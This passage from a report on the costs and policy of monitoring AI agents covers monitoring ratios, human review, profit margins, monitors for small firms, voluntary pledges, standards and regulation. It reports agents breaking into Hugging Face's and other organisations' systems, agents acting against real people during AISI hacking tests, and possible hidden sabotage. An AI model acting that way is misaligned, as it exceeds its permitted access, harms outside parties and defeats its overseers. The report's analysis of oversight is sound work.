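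People will probably keep doing some of the work for longer, such as deciding whether to stop an expensive training run, telling a company that an agent has broken into its systems, and judging whether an automated investigator has misbehaved. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to clear its most serious alerts, so it needs people on call at all hours even if such alerts are rare.

Serious incidents can also take much more human time than planned. METR and Redwood Research expected to spend two days at OpenAI reviewing what its agents did in the Hugging Face incident. They spent six, despite using AI for much of the analysis.

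Automated investigators can therefore stop human review from growing in proportion to the number of runs. They can't eliminate the need for it unless developers let AI systems make the final decision about other AI systems.

### Who pays?

OpenAI says it won't charge customers for monitoring its internal research. The company doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, according to The Next Web, so its investors presumably bear the cost for now.

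Whether developers can also absorb the cost of monitoring customers' agents depends on their profit margins. Barclays estimates that some leading labs have gross margins above 80% on inference, according to Wallstreetcn. At an 80% margin, $100 of sales costs $20 to serve. Monitoring all of that output at a ratio of 20% would add $4 and cut the margin to 76%. At a ratio of 80%, as in the deepening case, it would add $16 and cut the margin to 64%.

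A developer could therefore absorb the cost of monitoring at today's ratio without raising prices much, but would have more reason to charge for it if the ratio rose. Barclays expects margins to fall towards 65% over the long term as safety and compliance costs build up. It says the effect on profits will depend on whether labs can charge more per token or per completed task. Gross margins exclude most of what labs spend on research and training, so a lab with a high gross margin can still lose money.

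Even if prices stay the same, the chips used for safety work have to come from other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing between customers, safety research and capability research. Moving computing from customers to safety makes the service worse now. Moving it from capability research delays better models but gives safety research more time to catch up. Gan finds that if finishing the most advanced models would greatly improve the service, it is better to take the computing from customers. Otherwise, the lab should take some from capability research too.

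In Gan's baseline, doing customer-funded safety work early reduces an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, or an assumed 25% chance to 14%. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. They also apply to safety research, which produces knowledge that a lab can keep using. Monitoring mostly protects the work it checks, so a lab has to keep paying for monitoring as it produces more work.

### Small companies and open-weight models

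AISI describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another. For a company that runs a cheap model, a frontier monitor could cost far more than the work it checks.

Suppose a small company runs an open-weight model that costs 50 cents per million output tokens, including the chips. Its agent writes 100,000 tokens per run, for five cents, and it completes 200 runs a day. This table shows what it would cost to have another model read each run and write a 2,000-token verdict:

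| Monitor | Cost per run | Ratio | Agents and monitoring per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reading in short sections | 1.1 cents | 22% | $12.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 88 cents | 1,760% | $186 |

With a budget of 5%, or 50 cents a day, the company could afford an Astra check on about one run every two days. A frontier monitor makes sense for such a company only if a mistake could be very expensive, or if a cheap screen picks out the few runs that need it. Human review is much less of a problem, because if monitors flagged 0.05% of its runs, someone would have to examine one every ten days.

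OpenAI monitors customers' use of its Astra-class models, but the company runs an open-weight model on its own chips, which nobody monitors by default. The company could train its own activation probes, but a million labels would cost $50,000 by the earlier guess, almost 14 years of its spending on agents. If someone published a tested probe for each popular open-weight model, thousands of companies could share that cost.

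Small companies can also limit what an agent can do, at a cost that doesn't depend on how much it writes. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends limiting permissions, using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and testing emergency shutdowns. The guidance is intended partly for small and medium businesses, and it warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It covers tests of AI hacking and cyber-defence abilities rather than agents in everyday use, but the same precautions should reduce the damage an unmonitored agent can do.

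### Competition and voluntary promises

A developer that monitors more than its rivals will have higher costs, fewer chips for research or slower agents. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race between AI companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Barclays estimates that Western labs behind the frontier usually take 35 to 40 days to catch up with a leading model. A two-week pause in reinforcement learning like OpenAI's would use up more than a third of that lead.

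OpenAI paused anyway and accepted the 20% overhead, so competition doesn't make expensive safeguards impossible. But it did so soon after a serious incident, when customers and governments were paying attention. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom told Axios that the effort looked genuine, but that market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted.

Developers may not give oversight as much computing as they promise. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which was working on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never fulfilled the pledge and that its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for computing beyond its budget. Companies may find it harder to withhold computing from monitoring if staff can't start a run without it.

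### Minimum coverage, disclosure and reserved computing

A minimum coverage rule would stop developers from saving money by leaving some agents unmonitored. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), from Apollo Research, proposes six claims about monitoring for outside evaluators to test. The first is that monitors cover all of a developer's internal use of AI. A developer could easily meet that requirement alone with a 1% screen that checked everything but caught very little. The next two claims, that monitors would detect a rogue agent and that the monitors are themselves trustworthy, matter more but take more work to test.

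Developers could also disclose their monitoring overhead. This would let outsiders see whether spending was falling, but overhead would be a poor target. A developer that switched to a cheaper probe as good as its old monitor would report lower overhead and might look less careful, while one that paid for useless extra verdicts would look better.

The reported number could also be wrong. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company could cheat the basic version of their proposed computing log, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant 6% of all the company's computing, the error could still exceed all the computing used for monitoring. For example, if a developer monitored 20% of its computing, and monitoring took 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, it would use only 4% of its computing on monitoring.

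Reserving computing for safety work would make that work harder to cut when chips run short. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to reserve minimum shares of computing for customers and for transparent safety research. A fixed share for monitoring would be harder to choose. At today's ratio, a 5% reserve would cover a quarter of the full checks in the example above, but most of it would be unnecessary by 2028 if a fixed monitor stayed good enough.

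It would probably be better to set a minimum catch rate on realistic simulated attacks and let developers find the cheapest way to reach it. Evaluators would have to keep the attacks secret and update them, since developers might otherwise train their monitors to recognise the test.

### What standards and laws require

The UK's AISI has set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) states that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements, but hopes to help develop best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. AISI also has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, so it depends on the companies' goodwill.

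US guidance is voluntary too. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), by the standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, lists ten practices. Two directly concern monitoring. One is to watch for unexpected activity, and the other is to validate and secure the monitors. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. A developer that cut its monitoring ratio from 20% to 5% would not break any law by departing from this guidance or AISI's.

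California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is binding. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This approach gives developers a reason to describe their monitoring accurately, but leaves them considerable freedom to decide how much to do. In the EU, developers report on their models' monitorability under the code of practice.

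In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a developer would have to justify its monitoring, and could in principle defend a low ratio with evidence that its checks worked. OpenAI concedes that these documents can't yet be as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

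One objection is that such rules could protect the largest companies. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (2026), Ahmed argues that AI firms are using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. The objection applies most to requirements with large fixed costs, such as building a monitor, passing an audit or keeping reviewers on call. A requirement set as a percentage of a developer's computing would be more proportionate, and a rule that applied only to the most capable models would exempt most small companies. Neither would fully answer the objection, because a small company trying to build a frontier model would still have to comply.

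Another objection is that the rules could become outdated. *Trust but Verify* warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. A rule written in 2025 might have required monitors to read every model's chain of thought, which has since become less informative in some models. Rules that specify catch rates would become outdated more slowly than rules that specify methods.

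### What an incident costs compared with monitoring

Monitoring pays for itself when the losses it prevents exceed its cost:

**Expected loss without monitoring × share of the loss prevented > cost of monitoring**

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on agents, and finding a bad run prevents all the damage it would have done. The last column shows how large the expected yearly damage must be for each option to pay for itself:

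| Monitoring | Yearly cost | Bad runs found | Expected damage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | $5 million | 22.5% | $22 million |
| Screen, then full checks | $5 million | 85.5% | $5.8 million |
| Full check of everything | $20 million | 90% | $22 million |

Moving from the screen to full checks of everything costs another $15 million and finds only 4.5% more of the bad runs, so it is worthwhile only if the expected damage exceeds $333 million a year. But if the screen misses all hidden sabotage and a full check would catch 90% of it, the extra spending is worthwhile once the expected damage from sabotage alone exceeds about $17 million. How much to spend therefore depends heavily on whether the screen misses bad runs at random or misses the most damaging ones.

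The number of recent incidents suggests that expected damage is substantial. Barclays cites a count of ten incidents involving OpenAI's models between July and September 2026, including break-ins at other organisations, and ten involving other labs' models. Most of the damage from these incidents is hard to measure. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its systems. After agents took action against real people during one of AISI's hacking tests, the institute paused its riskiest tests and assigned several teams to improving security, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It reported the incident in August and could not resume most of its testing until around the end of September.

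Avoiding such pauses would not by itself justify a 20% ratio. Over a year, 20% of an agent budget would pay for 73 days of the agents' work, while a two-week pause loses at most 14 days. Monitoring would have to prevent more than five such pauses a year to cover its cost, or slightly more than one at a 5% ratio. A pause may cost the developer more than 14 days of work if it delays a profitable product, or less if other work can use the idle chips.

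The stronger case for spending 20% is that it could prevent rarer and larger losses. If an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the additional $15 million a year would only have to reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points to be worth spending. Nobody can measure such a small change, so a developer can use this argument to justify almost any amount of monitoring, or dismiss it because the benefit is unproven.

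Much of the damage would also fall on others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face and its users bore some of the consequences. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to buy less monitoring than would be best for society. Making developers pay for the damage their agents cause would narrow that gap, except for losses large enough to bankrupt the company.
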